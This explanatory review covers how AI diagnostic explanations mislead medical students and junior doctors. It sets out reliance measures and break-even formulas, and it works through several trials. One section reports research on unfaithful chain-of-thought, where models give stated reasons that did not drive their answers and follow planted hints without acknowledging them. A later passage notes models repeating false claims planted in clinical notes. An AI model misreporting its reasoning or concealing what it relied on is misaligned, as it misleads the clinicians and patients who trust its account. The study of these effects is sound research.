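# Safeguards against misleading AI explanations for medical students and junior doctors

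## What AI explanations are and how reliance on them is measured

AI tools now suggest diagnoses and treatments to medical students and junior doctors and give reasons for them, but some of those reasons are wrong in ways that a beginner cannot see. Safeguards against misleading explanations are design features, teaching methods and supervision rules that aim to limit the harm. Testing a safeguard requires an agreed definition of "explanation" and a measure of how often people follow explanations when they should not.

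A plausible error is a wrong answer or reason that seems sound to someone without the knowledge to refute it. For example, a student might ask a chatbot about a vignette, a written patient case of the kind used in examinations. In this invented case, a young man has sharp chest pain that eases when he leans forward. His electrocardiogram, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows ST-segment elevation (a raised stretch in each beat) almost everywhere. The chatbot answers "heart attack" and adds that ST elevation indicates heart muscle short of blood. The man actually has pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, which also raises the ST segment. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two conditions to show that such an explanation sounds authoritative whichever one the patient has. The chatbot's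 reason is correct as general medicine, but it leaves out the leaning forward and the spread of the ST changes. A student who does not know that these count against a heart attack will not notice the omission.

### Kinds of explanation

An AI explanation is anything a system shows as the reason for its answer. The most common kind is now text from a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of writing to continue a passage. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with 101 radiologists, compared a bare diagnosis with a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses and with a "chain of thought", a step-by-step account of the reasoning. Khanna and colleagues print one item about a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack who needs a lipid-lowering drug. The AI's text is much like what a supervising doctor might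 write. It compares his cholesterol and triglycerides with their targets, places him in a very high-risk group and argues for a statin ahead of a fibrate.

Heat maps explain an image tool's prediction by colouring the parts of a scan or photograph that weighed most in it. A second program usually draws them after the prediction is made. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguishes such after-the-fact explanations from models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. One of her examples is a study that used three neural networks, each more than 82% accurate, to sort brain scans by stage of dementia. The researchers marked the regions that mattered using LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. These regions differed between networks. Because LIME only approximates the network, its map may misdescribe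 what the network did. A heat map also does not explain how the network used the region it marks, so a map centred on the right spot can accompany a wrong diagnosis. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that persuasive but incorrect visualisations can make clinicians overconfident.

A third kind of explanation shows past cases with known diagnoses that the model treats as similar to the new one. Skin-diagnosis tools often pair a prediction with an explanation, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Similar images suit that field well, but the user has to make the comparison, and trainees (medical students and doctors in early postgraduate training) are still learning to compare lesions.

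### Why a wrong answer can come with a good reason

A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text before it. Once the model has answered "heart attack", the likely continuation is the kind of sentence textbooks use to support that diagnosis. At that point, the patient's true condition affects the explanation only through the case description. Khanna and colleagues write this as Pr(e | x, θ) = Pr(e | x), which means that, given the model's answer x, the explanation e does not depend further on the true diagnosis θ. They conclude that explanations of right and wrong answers are equally good on average.

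That equality is a premise of their model, and it is probably a little too strong. Wrong answers cluster in atypical cases, where the explanation has to leave out findings that don't fit. A specialist may notice this, but a beginner has less knowledge to check the explanation against. People tend to hedge and stumble when they explain something they are unsure of, and listeners use those signs, but a language model's prose can stay smooth throughout. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* documents a small example in which GPT-4o mini defined an aneurysm correctly, then claimed that the radiology report did not describe its position, although the report did.

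A model's stated reason may have played no part in producing its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model actually used. Those mechanisms are hard to read directly, so researchers mostly change the input and check whether the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, and the model predicted low parathyroid hormone as a result of DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited the facial features, but removing them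 did not change its answer, while removing the heart defect did. Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts made a difference when removed.

I would not read that as "77% of the reasons are fake".

If a case contains four clues to the same diagnosis, removing any one can leave the answer unchanged, even if the model used all four. This redundancy may also explain why correct answers scored lower on the test than incorrect ones (21% against 40%), which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign of shortcuts. Some of the changes in answers may be noise, because rewording alone altered the answer to the newborn question in one version out of three. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards.

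Work on larger systems supports a weaker version of the claim. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that three widely used commercial models readily followed hints planted in medical questions without acknowledging them. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason at length before answering were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although it tested only one type of hint. However, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that many products hide this reasoning from users or show them a summary that a smaller model wrote.

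An unfaithful reason can still be medically correct, and a student can learn from it. But the student may confirm that the reason is correct and assume that the answer is too. In the chest-pain case, the sentence about ST elevation would agree with a textbook, but the diagnosis would still be wrong.

### Following and rejecting

Researchers sort each decision by whether the AI was right and whether the user went along with it.

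| | User follows the AI | User rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance often takes the form of a commission error, in which the user chooses the specific wrong answer that the AI promoted. It is usually attributed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it. But the table defines overreliance by outcome, so it can occur without any carelessness. The medical students whom Khanna and colleagues tested got 61.7% of baseline questions right on their own, while the AI, GPT-4o, got 73.4% right on the full question bank. A student who followed it every time would probably have scored better than alone, and would have overrelied on roughly 27% of questions. Such a student lacks a way to tell good advice from bad. A safeguard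 that only lowers trust in all of the AI's advice will move decisions from the overreliance cell to the underreliance cell.

Underreliance is also a problem. Hildt describes a Danish trial in which a model analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The model missed fewer arrests than the dispatchers did, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who did not. The tool's false alarms and its failure to give reasons may have contributed, but nobody has studied the cause. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

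Counting how often users agree with an AI is not enough to measure reliance, because they may have reached the same answer independently. Better experiments record users' answers before and after the advice. They can then report how often users who started wrong adopt correct advice, and how often users who started right resist incorrect advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used this method with 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the advice carried a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% otherwise, but their resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. The physicians judged which citations were supportive, so part of that gap may exist because those who were already persuaded were more likely to rate a citation as supportive.

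Reliance can also be measured by degree. Khanna and colleagues asked students to spread 100 percentage points over five options before and after the advice, then worked out how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the shift. If the AI's accuracy is μ and its errors fall evenly on the four wrong options, Bayes' rule implies that its recommendation should multiply the odds on the recommended option (the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong) by 4μ / (1 − μ). A student who moves from 30% to 85% has multiplied the odds by about 13, which fits an AI that is right 77% of the time. (The paper's commentary on this example gives about 85%, but its formula gives 77%.) The AI's true accuracy of 73% would justify a move to 82%, so this student trusts it slightly too much.

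### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. If a student marks 20 answers as "80% sure" and 16 are right, the student is well calibrated at that level. If only 12 are right, the true rate is 60% and the student is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The same calculation works for an AI that attaches probabilities to its answers. Well-calibrated confidence is not always useful. Someone who says "60%" every time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from those ratings which answers to recheck.

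Confidence needs to be measured separately because it can change even when the answer doesn't. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings and their classification in 9.7%, and confidence rose far more often than it fell. The study had no comparison group that reread the images without AI, so rereading alone may account for some of the rise.

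### The net effect of an explanation

Let p be the AI's accuracy, g the gain in users' accuracy from an explanation when the AI is right, and h the loss when it is wrong. Averaged over all cases, the effect is

net effect = p × g − (1 − p) × h.

Setting this to zero gives p × g = h − p × h, so p × (g + h) = h, and the break-even accuracy is

p = h / (g + h).

Explanations do more harm than good on average if the AI's accuracy is below a break-even value. If the gain from an explanation when the AI is right equals the loss when it is wrong, the AI must be right half the time to break even. If the loss is twice the gain, it must be right two thirds of the time.

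Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that students placed on the correct option. Correct explanations raised it by g = 6.3 percentage points, and incorrect ones lowered it by h = 4.9. With p = 0.73, the net effect is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or +3.3 points, and the break-even AI accuracy is 4.9 / 11.2, about 44%. The threshold is very different for other groups of users. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of a dermatology study, puts the gain for lay people at about 13% and the loss at about 21%; if both are percentage points, break-even is 62%. If correct explanations bring no gain, as Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, only a perfect AI would break even.

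Three statistical terms recur in these experiments:

- A percentage point is a plain difference between two percentages: a rise from 50% to 55% is 5 points, though it is a 10% relative increase.
- An odds ratio divides one group's odds of being right by another's: 75% right is odds of 3, 60% right is odds of 1.5, and the ratio is 2, which does not mean "twice as accurate".
- A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value.

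In Khanna's experiment, that interval runs from 1.8 to 8.0 points for the loss h and from 4.9 to 7.7 points for the gain g. Even with the largest loss and smallest gain in those ranges, the break-even accuracy is 62%, which is still below the AI's accuracy.

Some studies report the two terms of the formula already multiplied out. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI assistance corrected residents' wrong diagnoses in 4.1% of patients and overturned correct ones in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. These figures measure the effect of having AI assistance, whereas Khanna's compare AI advice with and without an explanation, so the two sets should not be combined in one calculation.

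The formula gives every error the same weight, so a missed heart attack counts as much as a missed sprain, which clinicians would not accept. It also covers only the decision at hand, so it doesn't measure never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training.

### How many trainees use these tools, and how often the tools err

Student use of AI is common in the surveys collected in *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026), though the survey questions differed. In Austria, 80% of 438 students had used AI for their studies or assignments, and in Nigeria, 44% of those surveyed reported using it during clinical training. The most common uses in the Austrian survey were explaining concepts and answering questions about medical content, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how many students consult a chatbot about a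 real patient.

Error rates depend heavily on the model and the test. The six models that Bolla and colleagues examined in 2026 got between 13% and 45% of their exam questions wrong, and GPT-4o got about 27% wrong in Khanna's question bank. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones should do better on the same questions. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports on a 2026 study that gave nine leading models more than a million prompts and found that they can repeat false medical claims planted in realistic hospital notes. Exam vignettes are tidier than hospital records and don't test for this kind of error.

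The net gain is larger when the AI is more accurate. With Khanna's g and h, it would be 5.7 points instead of 3.3 if the AI were right 95% of the time. That assumes h stays at 4.9, which is doubtful, since a trainee who rarely catches the tool in a mistake has less reason to check its next answer.

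## How much harm wrong explanations do to trainees

Two studies have measured how much accuracy medical students lose when an AI explanation is wrong. Teng and colleagues found a loss of 12 percentage points among students who saw misleading explanations instead of none. Khanna and colleagues measured only the harm that explanations added to a bare recommendation, and found a loss of 4.9 points. The studies also differ on how much correct explanations help, and this difference greatly affects whether trainees should see explanations at all.

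### A trial with deliberately wrong explanations

*Study*, a news article by Solan (2026), reports that the 111 students in the trial by Teng and colleagues had finished their foundational courses but not started their main clinical rotations. The researchers randomly assigned 37 students to each of three groups, and every student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. One group saw correct AI-generated explanations, another saw misleading ones, and the control group saw none. All the explanations had a similar length and format, so students could not spot a bad one by its appearance. The misleading explanations often drew a wrong conclusion from accurate premises, as the chatbot did in the chest-pain case.

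Solan reports commission errors as a share of wrong answers: 70% in the misleading group, 25% in the control group and 30% in the group with correct explanations. Multiplying these figures by the proportion of answers that were wrong gives commission errors as a share of all answers. Students in the misleading group chose the promoted wrong option in 64% of all answers (0.91 × 0.70). Students in the control group chose the same option in 20% (0.79 × 0.25), although nothing promoted it to them.

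| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| **Wrong option promoted in the misleading group** | 20% | 23% | 64% |
| **Any other wrong option** | 59% | 54% | 27% |
| **Mean confidence (3-point scale)** | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The misleading explanations raised the promoted option's share of answers by 44 percentage points. In the control group, 80% of answers went to other options, so the explanations shifted about 55% of those answers (44/80) to the promoted option. If they shifted right and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy would fall from 21% to about 9.5% (0.45 × 21%). Observed accuracy was 9%, so students who would otherwise have answered correctly were apparently no better at resisting the explanations than other students.

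Most of the students probably did not know the answers. If each question had five options, guessing would put 20% of answers on the correct option and 20% on any particular wrong one, which is almost exactly what happened in the control group. Some students may have known some answers and held misconceptions about others, but on average the questions were too hard for them. The trial is therefore mainly evidence about students who have no answer of their own and read a persuasive wrong one. That situation must be common in training, but the harm is different from talking a student out of a correct diagnosis. Accuracy also started so low that it could fall by at most 21 points, and it fell by 12.

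The effect varied widely by question. For the most persuasive items, 82% of students in the misleading group chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of the control group. For less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%. Had the researchers written a different set of errors, the average loss across the 25 items could therefore have been much larger or smaller.

Confidence rose by about half a point on the 3-point scale in both groups that saw explanations, including on questions that students got wrong. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In the misleading group, confidence was about the same for both, which Teng and colleagues describe as a loss of calibration. The evidence for that loss is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The 37 students in the misleading group answered 25 questions each, and only about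 83 of their 925 answers were right. Many of those were probably lucky guesses, and students have little reason to feel confident in a guess. The rise in confidence on wrong answers is better supported and more worrying, because a student who feels sure is less likely to ask for help.

The result for the group with correct explanations is the hardest to understand. Its students scored only 2 percentage points above the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the correct explanations had named the right option as openly as the misleading ones promoted a wrong one, and had shifted the same 55% of available answers, accuracy would have risen from 21% to about 64% instead of 23%.

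Solan does not report whether the correct explanations named the right option. The gap most likely arose because they described the relevant medicine but left students to draw the conclusion, which students with little clinical knowledge could not do. If so, the two groups' explanations differed in how directly they pointed to an answer as well as in whether they were true. The wrong reasoning might also have been easier to follow, but that alone probably would not produce such a large difference.

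Teng and colleagues conclude that, for these students and this task, the harm from misinformation is "more potent and robust" than the benefit of correct guidance. The harm is well supported, but the lack of benefit may not apply to an ordinary chatbot, which usually states its answer and then gives reasons for it.

Each student in the misleading group saw 25 explanations, all of them wrong. Real tools give a mix of right and wrong explanations, and a single explanation can be partly right. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing fully correct with fully wrong explanations may exaggerate the effect. The study could also understate it, because a student who sees 25 wrong explanations in a row has more chance to become suspicious than one who sees a single wrong explanation among many right ones. The design can't separate these possibilities. The published figures also come from an unedited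 early version of the paper, so they could still change.

### An experiment with the AI's own errors

Khanna and colleagues tested 257 more advanced students, who were in the fourth to sixth years of a medical school attached to Zhongnan Hospital in Wuhan. All were still students, though the paper often calls them physicians. Their baseline score of 61.7% was far above guessing. Each student worked through 15 written cases and chose a drug from five options, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The task was therefore to choose a treatment, although the paper refers to "diagnostic accuracy".

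The errors in this experiment were GPT-4o's own, so they were as persuasive as that model's errors naturally are. The researchers had it answer all 817 questions in a bank used for Chinese medical education and practitioner exams, and they kept its mistakes along with the reasons it gave for them. Students also had incentives to try hard. They earned about 108 yuan (15 US dollars) on average for an hour's session, roughly five times the local minimum wage, and more accurate answers increased a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

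About half the students saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and the others saw only the recommendation. Explanations raised the average probability that students assigned to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong.

That 14.3% deserves attention, because those students had seen no explanation at all. Their first answers show how much of the damage a bare recommendation can do. Khanna and colleagues split the cases where the AI erred by whether the student's first choice had been right:

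- Students who started with the right drug ended with 35.7% on it after a bare recommendation and 21.3% after an explained one.
- Students who started with a wrong drug ended with 4.9% and 3.6% on the right one.

About three in ten first choices must have been right for these figures to average 14.3%. Students whose first choice was right typically gave the correct drug only about a third of the probability after reading a wrong recommendation with no explanation. Adding an explanation lowered this by another 14 percentage points. Removing explanations would have reduced the harm to these students, but most would probably still have changed their minds.

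When the AI was right, explanations were most useful to students whose first choice was wrong. Of these students, 88.4% ended on the correct drug if they saw an explanation, compared with 74.6% if they did not. Students who had already chosen correctly gained almost nothing, since 96% of them ended on the correct drug without an explanation. Explanations helped students who needed correcting but harmed those who had been right, and students could not tell in advance which group they were in.

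Khanna and colleagues also split students at the median by the accuracy of their first answers and by their confidence. Students with high accuracy and low confidence gained 3.6 points from explanations of correct advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of incorrect advice. At the AI's actual accuracy, the net effect was a loss of 0.7 points. Students with low accuracy and high confidence gained 14.9 and lost 3.7.

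The paper calls the first group "humble experts" and the second "overconfident novices". These labels make the result sound firmer than it is. The analysis was exploratory, and when the AI was wrong, the effect of explanations did not differ significantly between groups. Part of the pattern also reflects the low starting point of students with low accuracy. They put only about 10% on the right drug when a wrong recommendation came without an explanation, so adding an explanation could not lower that share by 12 percentage points.

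Explanations also increased students' confidence when the AI was wrong. The confidence score is the sum of the squares of the five probabilities a student gave. It ranges from 0.2 for someone who puts 20% on every option to 1 for someone who puts everything on one. After wrong advice, the average score was 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one. For a student dividing the probability between two options, those scores correspond to splits of about 91 to 9 and 94 to 6. Students who read a wrong explanation gave the correct drug an average probability of 9%.

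With explanations, their average confidence was still higher when the AI was right (0.922) than when it was wrong (0.886). Explanations narrowed that gap from 5.0 points to 3.6. In Teng's misleading group, by contrast, confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations damage students' ability to tell good advice from bad. Their evidence is that explanations increased the shift towards the recommended drug by 7.7 points when the advice was wrong and by only 2.3 when it was right. But students had less room to shift when the AI was right, because many of them had already chosen its drug.

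The problem is smaller when measured by the AI accuracy implied by each student's shift, which takes the starting point into account. For wrong advice, this implied accuracy averaged 75.8% without an explanation and 79.2% with one, so students trusted the AI only somewhat more than its true accuracy justified.

### How accurate the AI would have to be

With these losses and gains, the net-effect formula gives a break-even accuracy of about 44% for Khanna's students. For Teng's, the gain g is 2 points and the loss h is 12, so the break-even accuracy is 12 / (2 + 12), or about 86%. GPT-4o's accuracy of 73% was well above the first threshold and well below the second.

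The 86% break-even accuracy is uncertain because it depends on a 2-point gain that may not exist. If the 925 answers in each group were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to +6 points. The true interval is wider because answers from the same student tend to be similar. If the gain were 6 points, the break-even accuracy would be 67%.

The control conditions also differ. Teng's control students had no AI, so the 12-point loss includes the full effect of being pointed to a wrong answer. Khanna's control students had the AI's recommendation, so their baseline already includes much of that effect.

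Khanna's data allow a rough version of Teng's comparison, with students' first answers as the condition without AI. When the AI was right, about 60% of first choices were right, by the same calculation as before, and students who saw explained advice ended up placing 94% probability on the correct drug. When the AI was wrong, about 30% of first choices were right, and these students ended up placing 9% on the correct drug. The gain from right advice is therefore about 34 points and the loss from wrong advice about 21, which gives a break-even accuracy of 21 / 55, or 38%. This estimate mixes two measures (the share of first choices that were right and the probability placed on the right drug), and it lacks a comparison group that reconsidered the questions without AI. But 38% is so far below 86% that the difference in control conditions cannot be the main reason the two studies disagree.

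The main reason is that correct help benefited Khanna's students much more than Teng's. Khanna's students gained about 34 points from correct advice with an explanation, while Teng's gained 2 points from a correct explanation. Whether an explanation is likely to help a trainee therefore depends on whether it states an answer and whether the trainee knows enough to use the reasoning.

Even by Teng's figures, explanations would do more good than harm if the AI were right often enough. If it were right 95% of the time, the net effect would be a gain of 1.3 points (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 12). At 73%, it would be a loss of 1.8 points.

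### Whether experience protects

Teng's and Khanna's participants were all students, so neither study can show whether the problem fades with training. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had earlier examined this in an experiment with 27 radiologists, who read mammograms with AI suggestions. Sánchez cites it among the studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. By 2026, the usual conclusion was that experience makes clinicians harder to mislead but not immune. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested this within a single training programme.

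Twenty radiology residents took part. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident assessed 15 invented cases, which were written descriptions of mammogram or ultrasound findings. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them and agreed on the correct answers.

Every case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. The researchers made two versions of each case, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case. Residents then classified the findings on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine screening in a year.

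The early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the AI was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For the advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. In the cancer cases, where a wrong AI estimate made the lesion look less dangerous than it was, the early-stage residents chose correctly 92% of the time (23 of 25) when the AI was right and 48% (12 of 25) when it was wrong. With so few decisions, the size of the drop is uncertain, but the direction is clear.

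The early-stage residents had some doubts when the AI was wrong, but these were too weak to change what they did. On a 5-point scale, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 when it was right and 3 when it was wrong. For the advanced residents, the medians were 5 and 1.

The 32-point drop among early-stage residents is larger than the losses Teng and Khanna found, but it measures something else because no resident worked without AI. Their 77.3% may be higher than what they would have scored alone, and their 45.3% may be lower. In the formula's terms, the 32 points are the gain g plus the loss h, and the two can't be separated using the study's data.

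The study also can't separate the effect of seniority from that of the breast-imaging rotation, because all of the advanced residents had completed the rotation. If the rotation is what protects residents, a programme could restrict their use of AI until they have finished it, whereas general experience takes years to build up.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern for tooth decay (caries). The study tested six final-year dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists in Amsterdam. Each examined X-rays showing 369 tooth surfaces, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspected decay. The errors were the tool's own. The tool almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed 45% of the lesions identified by a panel of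 three experts.

| | Lesions found, alone → with AI | Healthy surfaces recognised, alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Dental students** | 59% → 60% | 95% → 97% |
| **General dentists** | 72% → 64% | 92% → 97% |
| **Dental radiologists** | 78% → 70% | 91% → 94% |
| **AI tool alone** | 55% | 99% |

All three groups marked lesions more cautiously, as the tool did. Students, who were already missing many lesions, had a small but statistically significant improvement in overall accuracy. The dentists' and radiologists' overall accuracy did not change significantly, but they found fewer lesions. An 8-point drop for a radiologist means about 12 more missed lesions among the 152 in the set. The study can't prove that the tool made experienced readers worse, because each group had only six people and the AI session always came second. It does give a reason to doubt that seniority alone protects them.

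Confidence rose in every group, for wrong assessments as well as right ones. Among students and dentists, confidence also became a less useful guide to whether an assessment was right, while radiologists' confidence still differed more clearly between right and wrong assessments.

The type of error may explain why experienced clinicians resisted the AI in one study and followed it in the other. The breast-imaging cases described the findings in words that the advanced residents understood, so they could tell when a risk estimate contradicted the description. Early decay appears on an X-ray as a faint shadow that even specialists judge differently, and the tool's typical mistake was to leave it unmarked. A missing mark gives readers nothing to check, and they can easily take it as reassurance. If this is right, experience protects clinicians when they can check the AI's output against something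 they know well, and much less when they are unsure or when the error is an omission.

One of these tools showed a percentage with a brief interpretation, and the other drew marks on an image. Neither gave a full explanation, so the results are more about misleading advice than misleading reasons. Written reasons could have made the advice more persuasive or given the reader more to check.

Results from qualified doctors are also mixed. Physicians in the dermatology study described by Columbia DBMI kept their accuracy when the AI gave convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis. But NEJM Clinician reports that in a trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians trained in AI literacy reasoned significantly worse when GPT-4o's suggestions contained deliberately inserted errors.

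### From experiments to clinical work

In some of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good tool would be in use. Every explanation was wrong in Teng's misleading group, and half of the estimates were wrong in the breast-imaging study. Researchers use high error rates because studying errors that occur once in 50 cases would require far more participants. The total number of mistakes in an experiment is therefore a poor guide to practice. The loss per wrong explanation is more useful because it can be multiplied by a tool's actual error rate.

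Even that figure may change when errors are rare. Trainees may check less, but an answer clearly unlike the AI's usual ones might also stand out more. None of these four studies varied the error rate, so they don't show which effect is larger.

Some experimental procedures may have made participants more careful than usual. The residents had to rate their confidence in the AI's estimate for every case, a reminder that it might be wrong. Khanna's students recorded their own answer before seeing the recommendation, which ordinary chatbots do not require. The harm in routine use could therefore be greater than the measured 4.9 points. Teng's students gave only a final answer, so the researchers could not observe whether anyone changed their mind. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot exercise in which a similar group, second-year medical students, ranked their possible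 diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, which would make such changes visible.

Seeded errors are another difficulty because the researcher who writes them knows the right answer and can choose the most tempting wrong one. A model's natural errors include some that are just as tempting and others that any student would reject. Khanna avoids this problem by collecting real errors, but that ties the result to one model, and a stronger model's errors may be harder to spot.

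Each participant also used the AI in only one session, so the studies cannot show whether trainees become more careful after discovering a mistake, or whether they remember a false explanation and apply it to a later patient. The second possibility is especially important for students, who use explanations to learn as well as to decide. A student who accepts a wrong reason for choosing a statin during the experiment may repeat the error for years afterwards.

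Written cases leave out much of what happens on a ward. A junior doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a senior colleague, and any of these may expose a bad explanation before it does harm. But participants in these studies did not have other patients waiting or a pager going off. Someone else had also selected the relevant findings, whereas a trainee who describes a real patient to a chatbot may omit a detail that would have changed its answer.

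None of the four studies followed patients, and a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy can have very different consequences. In the tooth-decay study, the expert panel recommended monitoring rather than a filling for 87 of the 96 early enamel lesions, so overlooking one of those usually delays a check-up. But if an early-stage resident accepts a low risk estimate for a breast cancer, the cancer could be diagnosed late.

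Sánchez grades the evidence that reliance on AI harms performance as a "signal", his term for evidence from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses, including simulated reading experiments. There is stronger evidence for the overall effect of AI support in a few settings. He describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants in which AI-supported mammography found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did not increase the number of cancers that appeared between screening rounds. The trial measured the combined effect of the AI's right and wrong outputs, so it cannot show what happens to a patient when a trainee believes a wrong explanation.

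## Changing the form of the explanation

An explanation helps a user catch a wrong answer only if something in the explanation looks out of place. Fluent prose often gives no such sign, so designers have tried heat maps, similar past cases and more structured kinds of text. Some researchers favour showing the prediction without an explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these options on photographs of skin. The break-even figure for lay people given earlier comes from this study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a new title.

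### Four forms on the same photographs

The 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and its stated confidence. About a quarter of the participants saw nothing else, and the others saw one of three additions:

- The heat map had little to mark except the mole, so its colour was likely to fall there whether the prediction was right or wrong.
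- The similar images were three photographs from the model's training data, all with the diagnosis that the AI had predicted. If it wrongly predicted melanoma, users saw three melanomas that resembled the mole and no harmless moles that might have resembled it more.
- The text came from a separate language model, GPT-4V, which received the photograph and the AI's prediction and wrote reasons for that prediction. Its instructions did not ask whether the prediction was right.

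In one case the AI labelled an irregular but benign mole a melanoma. According to the text, one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a sign people learn to look for in melanoma. Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in the texts. More often, a text cited real criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly, and a beginner has trouble disputing such a claim.

The table shows the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their accuracy without AI. The last column applies the break-even formula to each row.

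| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction alone** | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| **Heat map** | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| **Similar images** | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| **Text** | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

Gains and losses both increase down the table, and the four break-even accuracies are within two points of each other. A form that helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones would have kept the gain and reduced the loss, which would have made its break-even accuracy clearly lower. The forms apparently differed in how strongly they drew people towards the AI's answer, but hardly at all in how well they helped people spot its mistakes.

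Text, the most persuasive form, also had the best average result because the AI was right five times out of six. Text raised overall accuracy by 7.7 points and the prediction alone raised it by 4.8, though the differences in overall accuracy between forms were not statistically significant. The larger loss in accuracy with text when the AI was wrong was only just significant (p = 0.035).

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of every explanation. When the AI was right, lay people did better with poorly rated text than with poorly rated heat maps or similar images. The text evidently persuaded people even when it was inaccurate or uninformative. When the AI was wrong, text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

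Xu and colleagues suggest similar images as a safer choice for the public, because comparing pictures takes effort and may discourage passive acceptance. Their results give this limited support, since similar images did less harm than text but more than heat maps or the prediction alone. This may be partly because every image supported the AI's prediction. Showing the most similar melanomas beside the most similar harmless moles would give users at least some contrary evidence.

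### Physicians and medical students

The study also tested 153 primary care physicians, with six years' practice on average, and 320 medical students. Their task was much harder. They saw a photograph with no patient history and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The researchers selected the images so that the AI's prediction was right for about 79% of them.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, heat maps by 21.6, similar images by 21.0 and text by 17.7. MIT IMES reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. This matches the averages, but the ranking could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for text compared with the prediction alone runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

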